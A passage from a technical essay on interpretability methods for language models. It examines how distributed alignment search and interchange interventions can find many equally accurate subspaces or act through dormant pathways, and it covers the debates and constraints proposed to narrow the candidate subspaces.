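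Moving a vector to an earlier layer can mislead for a related reason. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) studies directions from sparse autoencoders, which are learned dictionaries for describing hidden states. The most effective direction in Gemma-2-9B was at layer 28. Its closest matches in other layers were generally less similar and less effective the farther they were from layer 28. But adding the layer-28 vector itself at earlier layers worked about as well as adding it at layer 28.

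We would expect this if the intervening layers pass most of the vector along, so it does not show that the earlier layers ordinarily use that direction. An interchange along the direction at an earlier layer would be a better test, because it would have little effect if the inputs did not yet differ along it.

### DAS at every layer

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) trained DAS at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B, both before and after the MLP, the part of a layer that transforms each token's state separately from the others. The tasks were questions such as "What month is six months after August?", similar questions about weekdays and hours, and ordinary sums. For each task they looked for three variables at the last token: the starting concept (August), the offset (six) and the answer (February).

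The offset reaches the last token at about layer 15. Just before the MLP at layer 18, an interchange can change the starting month or the offset separately. Just after the MLP, interchange accuracy for the starting month falls by about 80 percentage points, and the answer can now be swapped.

| Variable at layer 18 | Site | Months | Weekdays | Hours | Addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| starting concept | before the MLP | 93.4% | 98.7% | 94.0% | 61.7% |
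| offset | before the MLP | 97.5% | 98.5% | 95.6% | 63.8% |
| answer | after the MLP | 85.2% | 98.3% | 94.3% | 96.6% |

The figures are test IIA for the best rank, which was 8 for months and weekdays and 14 to 16 for the other two tasks. They suggest that a subspace can stop working from one layer to the next because the model has already used the variable. If so, a failure after layer 18 would not show that the earlier subspace was wrong. Offset subspaces that work at layers 15, 16 and 17 are not necessarily three different representations, since the same information has to pass through all three layers before the model computes the sum.

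Feucht and colleagues measure how much the answer subspaces of different tasks overlap at the same layer, and find that they become more similar around layers 16 to 20. They do not compare one task's subspaces across layers, so their layer-by-layer scores show at which layers a variable can be changed, but not whether its directions stay the same across those layers.

Juan and colleagues compared the planes in which Gemma 4's number states trace circles across layers. The circle for the last digit was absent at layer 34, began to form at layer 35 and was clear by layer 38. The planes at layers 42 to 44 had the highest average overlap with those at other late layers, so the circle appeared several layers before its plane stabilized.

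Their multiplication experiments use trained subspaces. To compute 47 × 6, the model needs the product of the units digits, 7 × 6 = 42. Interchanges of this partial product worked best around layer 36, and the subspace learned there overlapped less and less with multiplication subspaces from later layers. Some of this decline may reflect a change in the variable represented, because by layer 43 the subspace for the full product aligned most closely with another intermediate result, the one that determines the higher digits.

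Subspaces found without intervention training depend on depth in a similar way. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) extracts the main directions of variation at each layer while a model infers a concept from examples. These directions overlapped little between layers early in the network and strongly from the middle onwards. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) finds that in Gemma 2 2B, the subspaces spanned by the most frequently active sparse-autoencoder directions fall into separate groups for early, middle and late layers. Random sets of 100 less active directions were close to orthogonal between layers, but the sets at two layers would usually contain unrelated features, so this does not show that individual features change direction between layers.

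### Mechanisms that work in parallel

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* provides a case where separate mechanisms are plausible. In a story where a technician goes by "they" and a customer then goes by "she", the model must choose a pronoun for the technician. If it retrieves the technician's pronoun, it should write "they"; if it repeats the latest pronoun, "she"; and if it follows an occupational stereotype, "he".

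*A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* reports a DAS subspace for each of three proposed mechanisms (recency, retrieval and stereotype), often at different layers, and tests each subspace on datasets designed to tell the mechanisms apart. In Gemma-2-9B, the recency subspace scored 0.99 on the dataset that isolates recency, while the other two subspaces scored 0.26 and 0.14. On the other two datasets, the recency subspace scored 0.12 and 0.00. Across the models tested, the retrieval and stereotype subspaces tended to succeed and fail together, so the evidence supports two distinct mechanisms better than three.

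A separate analysis of attention heads, which move information between tokens, supports this. Retrieval and stereotype shared a localised route that copied an occupation together with its pronoun, while recency used a more distributed route. Changing one route while holding the other at its unedited values would directly test whether each is sufficient.

These mechanisms are redundant only on some inputs. For example, if the story mentions just one person, a male-stereotyped technician who goes by "he", all three predict "he", and training on such stories would not distinguish them. Stories in which the predictions differ avoid this problem, but the mechanisms then compete, so an interchange in one may fail because another still promotes the answer for the base input.

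A mechanism can have many components without being redundant, because each component may do only part of the work. Feucht and colleagues found that 28 neurons, about 0.2% of the MLP at layer 18, do much of the addition at that layer. The neurons form clusters, and each cluster computes the sum's remainder after division by a different number, such as 2, 5 or 10. The remainders for 2 and 5 together determine the sum's last digit, but neither does so alone.

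### Counting every explanation of a tiny network

Méloux and colleagues studied networks with so few neurons that they could test every candidate, whereas no one can list all the working subspaces of a language model. An algorithm for XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true, might first compute "A or B" and "not both", then combine them. A mapping assigns each of these intermediate variables to a group of neurons and specifies which values of those neurons count as 0 and which as 1. Méloux and colleagues call a mapping perfect if its IIA is 1, and minimal if no other perfect mapping contains it.

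An XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons had 159 perfect minimal mappings for just two candidate algorithms. This figure counts combinations of possible places for several variables and possible ranges of values. A single variable could have at most 63 places, because six hidden neurons form only 63 non-empty groups.

In a second XOR network of the same size, four of 56 formulas for XOR had perfect mappings, with 12 mappings in total. The formula that combines "A or B" with "not both" had two possible locations, because "A or B" could be assigned to either of two neurons in the first hidden layer while "not both" stayed at the third neuron.

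Méloux and colleagues repeated the search in many networks. Among networks with at least one perfect minimal mapping, the median number of such mappings grew from 8 to 3,700 as the width of the hidden layers rose from two neurons to five. Fewer than 2% of all the trained networks had exactly one. The 159 mappings were unusually many for a network of width three. Networks of that size trained on various logic gates had about 10 on average.

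Training to a much lower loss did not remove the ambiguity. It modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fitted, but not the number of mappings per algorithm. Training a network to compute several gates at once had a clearer effect, with the number of mappings falling as the number of gates rose from one to four. This may be because a network with more to compute has fewer neurons to spare for each task.

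### From groups of neurons to learned subspaces

Swapping a group of neurons is a special case of the DAS edit in which the columns of P are coordinate axes. If two groups of equal size in one layer both reach an IIA of 1, DAS at that layer has at least two perfect solutions of the same rank. It may have many more, because it also searches the directions between the axes. But mappings that differ only in their value ranges produce the same swap, so they count as one DAS solution.

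These experiments also provide much less evidence than experiments on a language model. XOR has four possible inputs, so there are only 16 base-source pairs, each with a single true-or-false output. The arithmetic runs in Gemma 4 used thousands of pairs, with complete numbers as answers. More pairs and more detailed outputs rule out more subspaces, but a 3,840-dimensional state also has far more candidates to rule out.

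In the small networks, the number of mappings rose with width and fell as the network performed more tasks. Language models are much wider and perform many more tasks, and counts from networks of up to ten hidden neurons are not enough to determine which effect is larger at that scale. Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a larger network trained to recognise handwritten digits, but a circuit is a subset of the network's connections, so this is not a count of subspaces.

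They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should offer an explanation. Tanyel and Ayvaz's theory provides one for single directions at the last hidden state, but not for subspaces at intermediate layers.

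## Subspaces that work through a pathway the model does not normally use

Steering vectors can push a hidden state to values that no ordinary text produces. An interchange intervention copies only values that the model computed on another input, but swapping a subspace combines part of one run's hidden state with the rest of another's, and the later layers may never have received that combination. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that such a swap can produce the predicted answer through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs. They call this an interpretability illusion.

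### One patch in a three-neuron network

The effect needs both a disconnected direction, along which the inputs vary but to which the output does not respond, and a dormant direction, to which the output would respond but along which the inputs studied do not vary. Swapping along either direction alone does not change the output, but swapping along a mixture of the two can.

Makelov and colleagues give the example of a network that copies a number x. Its three hidden neurons, h₁, h₂ and h₃, take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x. Neuron 1 is disconnected, neuron 2 is dormant and neuron 3 passes the input on.

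Let the base be 1 and the source 5. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5), and their difference is (4, 0, 4). The edit swaps the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which mixes neurons 1 and 2 equally. The difference has a component of 4/√2 along v, so the edit adds (4/√2)v = (2, 2, 0) to the base state. The edited state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as the source's.

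| What the patch copies | Edited state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 1 | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 2 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| the direction v | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| the whole state | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |

After the patch along v, neuron 3 still has its base value of 1. The patch turns a difference in neuron 1, which does not affect the output, into activity in neuron 2, which is otherwise zero for every input.

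The directions v and (0, 0, 1) are at right angles, so their overlap is 0. Yet intervening on either one gives the source's output for every possible pair of inputs, so even complete outputs on unlimited data could not identify one of them as the right direction.

Patching is most effective along an equal mixture of the disconnected and dormant directions. If the patched direction lies between them, at an angle α from the disconnected one, the patch moves the state along the dormant direction by an amount proportional to cos α × sin α, which is largest at 45 degrees. The same thing can happen at higher ranks, because adding directions along which the inputs hardly vary does not change the patch.

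### The indirect-object test

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and that heads in later layers read this signal and copy the other name. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups of heads and seems to contribute little.

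They trained single DAS directions for the position signal at the last token, in both the 3,072 inner activations of the layer-8 MLP and the 768-dimensional hidden state after layer 8. The inner activations affect the rest of the model only through a matrix that maps them to 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 of their dimensions are disconnected from the rest of the model. The test sentences used names, objects, places and a template that did not appear in training.

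The main score is the percentage by which a patch lowers the log odds of the correct name over the repeated one. At 100%, the patch brings the average log odds to zero, so neither name is favored.

| Site | What the patch copies | Fall in log odds | IIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | the learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP | the direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP | all activations | −8% | 0.0% |
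| hidden state | the learned direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| hidden state | the direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| hidden state | the whole state | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Copying all of the MLP's activations slightly increased the model's preference for the right name, but copying just one direction within them reduced that preference by almost half. Most of the reduction depended on the disconnected part of the direction, which has no effect when copied by itself.

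By contrast, removing the disconnected part of the direction in the hidden state made little difference. Every direction in the hidden state can affect some later component, so Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part as the part that does not affect where the three main name-copying heads attend. The full direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly affects those heads' relative attention to the two names, compared with less than 0.04 for a typical random direction.

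Makelov and colleagues also ran an MLP with random weights alongside the trained one. They trained DAS on the random MLP's activations and added to the model only the change that the patch made to that MLP's output. The direction DAS found lowered the log odds even more than the one in the trained MLP. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so the direction must work because of where the MLP is in the network. The MLP receives the position signal, and later heads respond to its output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect similar directions in any MLP that lies between two components exchanging a signal.

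### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the test for an illusion also rules out explanations that everyone would accept, and that the examples in real models result from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions.

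The main counterexample is neuron 3 of the small network. The output does not depend on neuron 1, and it does not change when the neurons change in the proportions (0, −1, 2), since 2 × (−1) + 2 = 0. The direction (0, 0, 1) therefore has a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from input 5 into input 1 with only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The obviously correct direction loses 80% of its effect and would count as an illusion.

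This result depends on the remainder's length, which is 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe patching the subspace that the remainder spans, which requires rescaling the remainder to length one. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the loss larger, but in this network it restores the full output of 5. The test still doesn't single out v, with or without rescaling. The output responds to only one direction, so after rescaling v has the same remainder as neuron 3 and also passes. Without rescaling, v gives 2.6 and keeps more of its effect than neuron 3 does.

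Makelov and colleagues themselves show that the contrast between v and neuron 3 depends on the choice of coordinates. If we rotate the hidden state so that v is an axis, the input appears along v as x/√2 and the output multiplies it by √2. The other two axes can be chosen to make one disconnected and the other dormant, leaving v to carry the whole signal. Wu and colleagues make the related point that the network can be described as copying its input in two different ways. Makelov and colleagues answer that a real model doesn't allow such free rotation, because it would mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the attention heads, which seem to do different work.

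On the indirect-object test, Wu and colleagues consider an IIA of about 4% a failure to find anything, given that GPT-2 completes about 91% of the sentences correctly. They found IIAs of about 85% in an earlier DAS study. Their own replication gave about 70% for the hidden state after layer 8 and 4% for the MLP activations. Both groups therefore conclude that this MLP does little with the position signal. Anyone who relied on IIA would have rejected the MLP direction immediately.

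They also object to the log-odds score. If the model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 and a patch lowers it to 0.5025, the score is about 50% although almost nothing has changed. This objection is fair for examples where the model gives the two names nearly equal probabilities, but GPT-2's average log odds here were about 3.3, or 27 to 1. A 46.7% fall in the log odds leaves roughly 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues add that four heads write the position signal, so no single component should be expected to reverse the answer. The MLP direction therefore has a substantial effect, but it seldom changes the output.

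Wu and colleagues' reply is strongest on another experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues made the larger GPT2-XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained this way only has to return the source's answer, which many directions could probably do. The experiment shows how easily DAS can fit a single pair, but it's weak evidence about directions that generalise to new inputs.

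### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on the algebra and most of the measurements, but disagree about how to interpret a direction that works under intervention when ordinary runs do not produce its effect. Wu and colleagues say they would treat a well-supported example as "evidence of latent causal structure". On this view, the direction is a fact about the network because the weights respond to it. Makelov and colleagues want an explanation to describe how the unedited model computes its answer.

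Copying the whole MLP measures only a net effect, so the result is inconclusive. The MLP might contain two signals about position that cancel, and a patch along one direction would separate them. Makelov and colleagues concede that they cannot rule this out, but they consider it unlikely because random weights also give a working direction and because near-perfect cancellation would have to occur in MLP after MLP.

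I think the disagreement comes from two different claims. One is that changing the MLP direction can change the answer, which is true to the extent the scores show. The other is that the model uses this direction to choose the name, which needs evidence from the unedited computation that a successful intervention doesn't provide.

### When a part of the state does more than the whole

The MLP direction stood out because it had a larger effect than the whole activation that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz measured how common this is across their 90 tasks and 14 models. They compared effects with the total effect T, the change in log odds when the whole input is replaced. Patching the whole state at the readout has an effect of exactly T. Single directions trained there with cross-entropy had a significantly larger effect in 1,103 of 1,168 task-model pairs. The median effect was between 1.64T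 and 3.00T, depending on the model.

Swapping part of the state can change the output more than swapping all of it because, to first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If one part has a larger effect than the whole, the rest must have an opposite effect. In the three-neuron network, the direction halfway between the change in the state, (4, 0, 4), and the output weights, (0, 2, 1), is about (0.44, 0.55, 0.71). Swapping along it raises the output by 8.3, from 1 to 9.3, although the source's answer is 5. The remaining directions contribute −4.3, so swapping the whole state raises the output by 4.

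Cross-entropy favours such directions because the loss keeps falling as the effect grows. To test this, Tanyel and Ayvaz kept the same starting directions and training pairs but replaced the loss with a squared error whose target was each pair's total effect. The median distance from T fell to 3.0%, so the excess at the readout comes largely from the cross-entropy loss.

On agreement pairs that changed only the noun's number, each model's median DAS effect was between 1.20T and 2.14T, almost the same as the 1.17T to 2.09T on CausalGym's original pairs. This tested whether the noun itself was responsible for the excess, since the original pairs often change the noun along with its number, and an opposing effect of the noun could make whole-state patching look weak. DAS also exceeded T on new sentences, in all 13 models tested on unseen templates for the two-name version of the indirect-object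 task.

Inside the network, whole-state patching at one position may have much less effect than T, so researchers have to measure its effect at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this for 78 tasks in six models with up to a billion parameters, at every second layer and every region of the sentence. DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of the 18,221 sites that the change in the input could reach. Patching one region alone might understate its role if another region holds the same information, so they also measured how much each region added when patched together with one other. The effect of DAS still exceeded both measurements at 15,998 sites.

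At 4,300 sites, DAS had a significant positive effect but whole-state patching did not, even by this more generous measure. Most of the DAS effects at these sites were small, with a median of 0.04T, but one in ten was above about 0.43T.

In the review "I thought this movie was sweet, I cherished it", patching the whole state at "cherished" in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B produced about a tenth of the total effect, while patching only the DAS direction produced 86% of it. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held all later attention weights at their values in the base run, the DAS effect fell to 9% of the total, so the direction had worked mainly by making later positions attend more to the verb. Across all the sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the total excess but only about 10% of the effect of whole-state patching.

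This can mislead anyone who uses DAS to trace where a model holds information. In sentences beginning with "No" or "The", the first word determines whether "any" can appear later. In Pythia-1b, the largest effect of whole-state patching had moved from the first word to later words by layer 4. Yet between layers 6 and 8, DAS at the first word still had an effect of 1.1T to 1.4T, while patching the whole state there had an effect of at most 0.06T. DAS scores alone would suggest that the model was still relying on the first word.

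The choice of target also matters inside the network. Training on squared error with T as the target still produced an excess effect at most sites, because most sites normally contribute only part of T. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead used the effect of patching the whole state at the same site as the target, the learned effect stayed close to that value.

However, exceeding the whole state's effect is not a reliable sign of the illusion. In the three-neuron network, v has exactly the same effect as the whole state, so this comparison would not flag it. The hidden-state direction in GPT-2 has a larger effect than the whole state (140.7% compared with 123.6%), although Makelov and colleagues found good evidence that the model uses it. Whole-state patching measures how large an effect the model ordinarily produces through a site, but not which direction inside the site produces it.

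### Choosing between equally accurate subspaces

IIA often cannot reveal the excess. In 317 of the task-model pairs where DAS exceeded T at the readout, DAS and whole-state patching both had 100% accuracy. The same was true at 322 of the inner sites where DAS had the larger effect.

When subspaces differ in accuracy, the more accurate one does not necessarily match the model better. Per-model median accuracy at the readout was 0.96 to 1.00 for cross-entropy DAS, 0.86 to 0.94 for squared-error DAS, and 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching, which matches the model's accuracy on the unedited source inputs. Exaggerating the effect can correct pairs that the model gets wrong, so selecting for accuracy can favour the direction that departs furthest from the model's ordinary behaviour.

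Many subspaces may pass the same accuracy test, and the loss determines which one training finds. Cross-entropy favors subspaces with large effects, but this is not evidence that the model uses the selected subspace more than the others.

### States that no input produces

No input can produce the edited state (3, 2, 1) in the three-neuron network, since neuron 2 is always zero. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) argue in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that interventions often create such states. Suppose that a model's states fill a disc of radius r centred on zero. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which lies outside the disc. Combining coordinates from enough pairs of states will produce a state outside almost any shape, because the set of ordinary states rarely contains every combination of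 its coordinates.

Grant and colleagues also compared edited and ordinary states for three methods: adding the difference between two averages, reconstructing states with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. For all three, the edited states were further from the ordinary ones than ordinary states were from each other, measured by how much one set of points must move to match another. Whether this difference undermines a method's conclusions depends on how it affects the later computation and on what the investigator wants to claim.

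A departure is harmless to a claim about the output if it has no effect on the later layers. For example, patching neuron 3 gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, but it differs from the ordinary state (5, 0, 5) only in a neuron that does not affect the output. Departures along directions that do affect behaviour can also be harmless. If later layers respond only to whether a coordinate is positive, an unusual positive value has the same effect as a common one.

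Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway that undermines the claim, or if it causes a change in behaviour that appears only in other contexts. Their example of a hidden pathway is a small network that assigns an input to class A if any of three units is active. One unit computes h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ and is inactive for every ordinary input. Adding the average difference between the classes to a class-B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). This unit is then 0.5 and the other two are zero. The network's answer changes to A, as an investigator would predict, but only because of a unit that never contributes to that answer in ordinary runs.

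They then add a context signal and a third class, C, to the network. The edited input stays in class A while the signal is weak but moves to class C once the signal passes 0.75. In an unedited run, the signal cannot cause a class C answer while it is below 1. If all the test examples have weak signals, the intervention looks entirely successful.

Whether an edit is harmless depends on the claim being tested. The state (3, 2, 1) differs from (5, 0, 5) by (−2, 2, −4), and this difference as a whole does not affect the output. The patch is therefore harmless to the claim that the output follows the source's number, but it is misleading as evidence that neuron 2 carries that number in ordinary runs.

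Grant and colleagues have no general method for identifying the pernicious cases, though they propose a loss that keeps edited states closer to ordinary ones. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a DAS edit is never larger than the full difference between the source and base states. It can still activate a pathway that copying the full difference does not, so a small edit is not necessarily safe.

### Why agreement between seeds does not rule this out

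Repeated training does not reveal that a subspace works through a pathway the model does not normally use if the training objective favors that subspace in every run. Tanyel and Ayvaz's cross-entropy directions at the readout closely matched across seeds, but their effects usually exceeded T, exaggerating what the model ordinarily does.

The three-neuron network shows why this can happen. If the loss always rewards a larger output, including one above the correct value of 5, the best direction is (0.44, 0.55, 0.71), unique up to sign. Every successful seed will return it, even though the patch from 5 into 1 raises the dormant neuron from 0 to about 2.5. If the loss instead rewards an output of exactly 5, a curve of directions is equally good, including v and neuron 3, so different seeds could return perpendicular directions.

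## Constraints that narrow the set of solutions

When several subspaces pass the same test, an investigator can add requirements to rule some out. The requirements can concern the form of the edit, its side effects, the size of its effect, the states it creates, or the pairs on which it must work. Each rests on an assumption about the model, and a false assumption can exclude the subspace the model uses.

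### Lookup tables in place of rotations

DAS rotates the hidden state, swaps some of the rotated coordinates and rotates back. The theory of causal abstraction behind it does not require a rotation, and any invertible function φ could take its place. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if φ can be any such function, a perfect alignment exists between every network that solves a task and every algorithm for that task. The theorem has five assumptions:

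- The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
- Different inputs lead to different hidden states at every layer.
- At every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
- The network solves the task.

The carry example shows why the theorem holds. Every sum has its own hidden state, so φ can act as a lookup table that identifies the sum, writes its carry into one coordinate and stores which sum it was in the others. After someone swaps the carry, φ⁻¹ can return any hidden state from which the model outputs 32. φ then contains the whole algorithm, so the model need not compute a carry.

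Sutter and colleagues tested whether training finds such a map, which the theorem does not establish. They trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of vectors are alike, meaning that the vectors match in both pairs or in neither. IIA fell substantially at the third layer when the map was a rotation, but stayed close to perfect at every layer when the map was a reversible neural network.

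The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80% even when the network had random weights. This figure is the best of five seeds on a true-or-false task, where guessing gives about 50% if both answers are equally common. The theorem does not guarantee this result, because a random network does not solve the task.

The results were more extreme for language models. On the indirect-object task, flexible maps reached near-perfect IIA in randomly initialised Pythia models of every size tested, from 31 million to 410 million parameters. The two smallest models do not learn the task even when fully trained.

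Some of these maps fail when tested on new inputs. When the training and test sentences had no names in common, IIA on the test sentences was low. A lookup table has no entry for a name that was absent from the training sentences, so requiring success on new inputs is a useful constraint.

### What linearity leaves open

Restricting the map to a linear subspace excludes lookup tables. A projector's number of degrees of freedom doesn't depend on the number of inputs, and the edit can only add part of the difference between two states the model computed.

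The measurements give this restriction some support. In the 410-million-parameter Pythia, an eight-layer flexible map scored almost perfectly throughout training, even before the model began to learn the task at about step 3,000. The linear map approached a perfect score only in the fully trained model. Sutter and colleagues think this suggests linear encoding but say they cannot justify the intuition formally. They also note that the linear map sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so the map may have learned part of the task itself.

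The linearity constraint assumes that the model encodes the concept in a flat subspace. This allows circular arrangements, such as the one models use for days of the week, because a plane can contain a circle. But a linear search will miss a concept that no subspace separates.

The restriction does not make the solution unique. Suppose a subspace has an IIA of 100% on a finite set of test pairs, and the edited model scores the right answer strictly above every other answer on each pair. The output changes continuously as the subspace rotates, so a small enough rotation leaves every answer the same. So if one linear subspace achieves this, infinitely many do. Solutions can also be far apart, as v and neuron 3 are in the three-neuron network.

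Requiring the fewest dimensions that still work removes spare directions, but it does not distinguish v from neuron 3, since both have rank one. It also relies on the assumption that the model does not store a concept twice, because if two directions carry the same signal, the smallest sufficient subspace may contain only one of them.

### Requiring other attributes to stay unchanged

Intervening on a subspace for a city's country should not also change the model's answer to a question about the city's language. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark based on this idea. It covers five kinds of entity, and each of its 3,552 cities has a country, language, continent, timezone, latitude and longitude.

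To test a subspace for the continent, an investigator takes the source state from a sentence about Tokyo and uses it to edit the model's run on "Paris is in the continent of". The answer should change to "Asia", but the same edit on "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French". The Cause score is the share of successes on the first kind of prompt, and the Iso score is the share of successes on the second kind, averaged over the other attributes.

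Ordinary DAS trains only for Cause. Multi-task DAS adds the cross-entropy for every attribute that should stay the same:

loss = L_Cause + (average of L_Iso over the other attributes).

The additional term can correct for confounded pairs. In the earlier model of "The author" and "The senators", with number along u and the noun along v, cross-entropy was lowest for a direction 22.5° away from u. Suppose we add a prompt for identifying the sentence's noun, and the model answers it from the coordinate along v. Swapping a direction at angle θ gives that coordinate the value sin 2θ − cos 2θ, which must stay negative for the noun to stay the same. This excludes every angle above 22.5°. If both terms have equal weight, the total loss is lowest at u.

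In Llama2-7B, multi-task training improved the average of Cause and Iso from 56.5% to 60.1% on new entities and from 57.3% to 65.6% on new prompts. Even an edit that does nothing averages about 50%. RAVEL generally keeps prompts that the model answers correctly, so such an edit has an Iso score near 100% and a Cause score near zero. Whole-state patching averaged about 40%. Larger subspaces generally had higher Cause scores but lower Iso scores, which is another reason to keep the rank small.

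Isolation excludes only subspaces that disturb a listed attribute. Subspaces with spare directions remain possible, as do those that work through a dormant pathway affecting only the target attribute.

The isolation term also assumes that the model can change one attribute without the others, which may be false. A city's country determines its continent. If a model works out the continent from the country, the isolation term would penalise the correct edit to the country, because that edit should change both. Multi-task DAS could separate language from continent, but not country from language or latitude from longitude. Huang and colleagues treat such failures as possible evidence about how the model organises its knowledge.

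### Matching the model's own effect

Cross-entropy favours subspaces that change the output more than whole-state patching does. Tanyel and Ayvaz remove most of this excess by giving the loss a target effect size, but this does not determine a direction, as we saw with the three-neuron network. To first order, every unit direction d with dᵀMd = τ minimises a loss that depends only on the average effect and is lowest at τ. When τ lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, these directions form a (D − 2)-dimensional surface.

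Setting a target for each pair is stricter than setting one for the average. In one of Tanyel and Ayvaz's examples, whole-state patching has an effect of 1 on each of two pairs. A direction with effects of 2 and 0 meets the average target but misses the target on both pairs. The direction v in the three-neuron network still meets the per-pair targets, because it matches whole-state patching on every pair.

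Concept DAS, which Bao and colleagues proposed in 2026, trains the edited run to match the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens by minimizing the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions. This excludes edits that make the source's answer too likely or disturb the probabilities of other tokens. When Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this loss at the last hidden state, the median effect in each model was between 0.91 and 1.06 times the total effect, but individual tasks ranged from −0.15 to 1.95 times.

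The source run's output, like the total effect, is too demanding a target for a single site inside the network. Whole-state patching had no significant positive effect at 4,630 sites. Subspaces trained with the Concept DAS loss had a significant positive effect at 3,720 of those sites, compared with 4,300 for subspaces trained with cross-entropy.

Both kinds of target also require the source to differ from the base only in the concept of interest. In the carry example, training on the source's output would reward an edit for producing 77 instead of 32.

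### Keeping edited states natural

Grant and colleagues add a penalty for states unlike those that the model ordinarily produces. For each edit, they collect ordinary states that have the variable values the edit is supposed to create. If an edit should combine one input's colour with another's shape, for example, they average the states from inputs with that colour and shape. The counterfactual latent loss compares the edited state ĥ with this average, h_CL:

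L_CL = ½‖ĥ − h_CL‖² − ½ cos(ĥ, h_CL).

Training adds this loss, multiplied by a chosen weight, to the usual DAS loss. When Grant and colleagues did this for Boundless DAS in a language model with 7 billion parameters, small values of the weight brought the edited states closer to ordinary ones without lowering IIA. So reaching that IIA did not require the less natural states.

The three-neuron network illustrates what the loss selects. Its ordinary states have the form (x, 0, x), and its output is 2h₂ + h₃. For an input of 5, the target state is (5, 0, 5). Each of the following directions correctly changes the output from 1 to 5.

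| Direction swapped | Edited state | Output | L_CL |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1)/√2, along which the states vary | (5, 0, 5) | 5 | −0.5 |
| neuron 3 | (1, 0, 5) | 5 | 7.6 |
| v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 | 11.6 |
| (0, 2, 1)/√5, to which the output responds | (1, 1.6, 1.8) | 5 | 14.0 |

The loss ranks v below neuron 3, as we would want. But the direction it ranks first includes neuron 1, which never affects the output, and the direction it ranks last is the one the output responds to. The loss favours natural states whether or not the rest of the network uses everything in them.

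Grant and colleagues also tested a version that compares only the parts of the two states inside the learned subspace. They used it on synthetic states with two informative dimensions and 16 noise dimensions, without the usual DAS loss. It reduced the distance to ordinary states from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting subspaces also transferred better to classes left out of training.

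This version can accept a disconnected direction because it never runs the later layers. In the three-neuron network, swapping neuron 1 gives that neuron exactly its target-state value, so the penalty reaches its minimum even though the output does not change. This problem could not appear in the synthetic data, because the classifier needed both informative dimensions. Grant and colleagues say that reducing the distance from ordinary states lowers the risk of activating hidden pathways but does not eliminate it.

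Another way to keep edits natural is to search only within a subspace U that contains the differences between paired states. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, to first order, this restriction cannot increase the largest possible excess over whole-state patching. They calculate an example in which the state has 2,048 dimensions and all pairs differ along one direction, at 80 degrees to the direction that the output responds to. The best unrestricted direction has 3.38 times the effect of whole-state patching. If U contains the shared direction and seven random ones, the best direction within U has about 1.03 times the effect. The restriction excludes most dormant directions, but in the three-neuron network it would also exclude neuron 3.

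### Adding more varied pairs

Besides separating properties that used to change together, more varied pairs can make a target much more informative. Suppose that the output responds linearly to the state with weights w, and that the edit must match whole-state patching on every pair. Then each difference Δ between a source and a base gives the equation

wᵀPPᵀΔ = wᵀΔ.

If the differences span all D dimensions, the equations can hold only if PPᵀw = w, so the subspace must contain w. At rank one, this leaves a single solution. In the three-neuron network, all the differences are multiples of (1, 0, 1), which is why many directions work. If the three neurons varied separately, only (0, 2, 1)/√5 would work.

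This argument relies on strong assumptions of linear responses, exact matches and differences in every dimension. It is most plausible at the last hidden state in a task with two answers, where w is nearly the same for every pair. Even there, it identifies the direction that determines the answer, and that direction may combine several concepts. At earlier layers, the model may also use different computations for different inputs if they vary enough to move the state in every direction.

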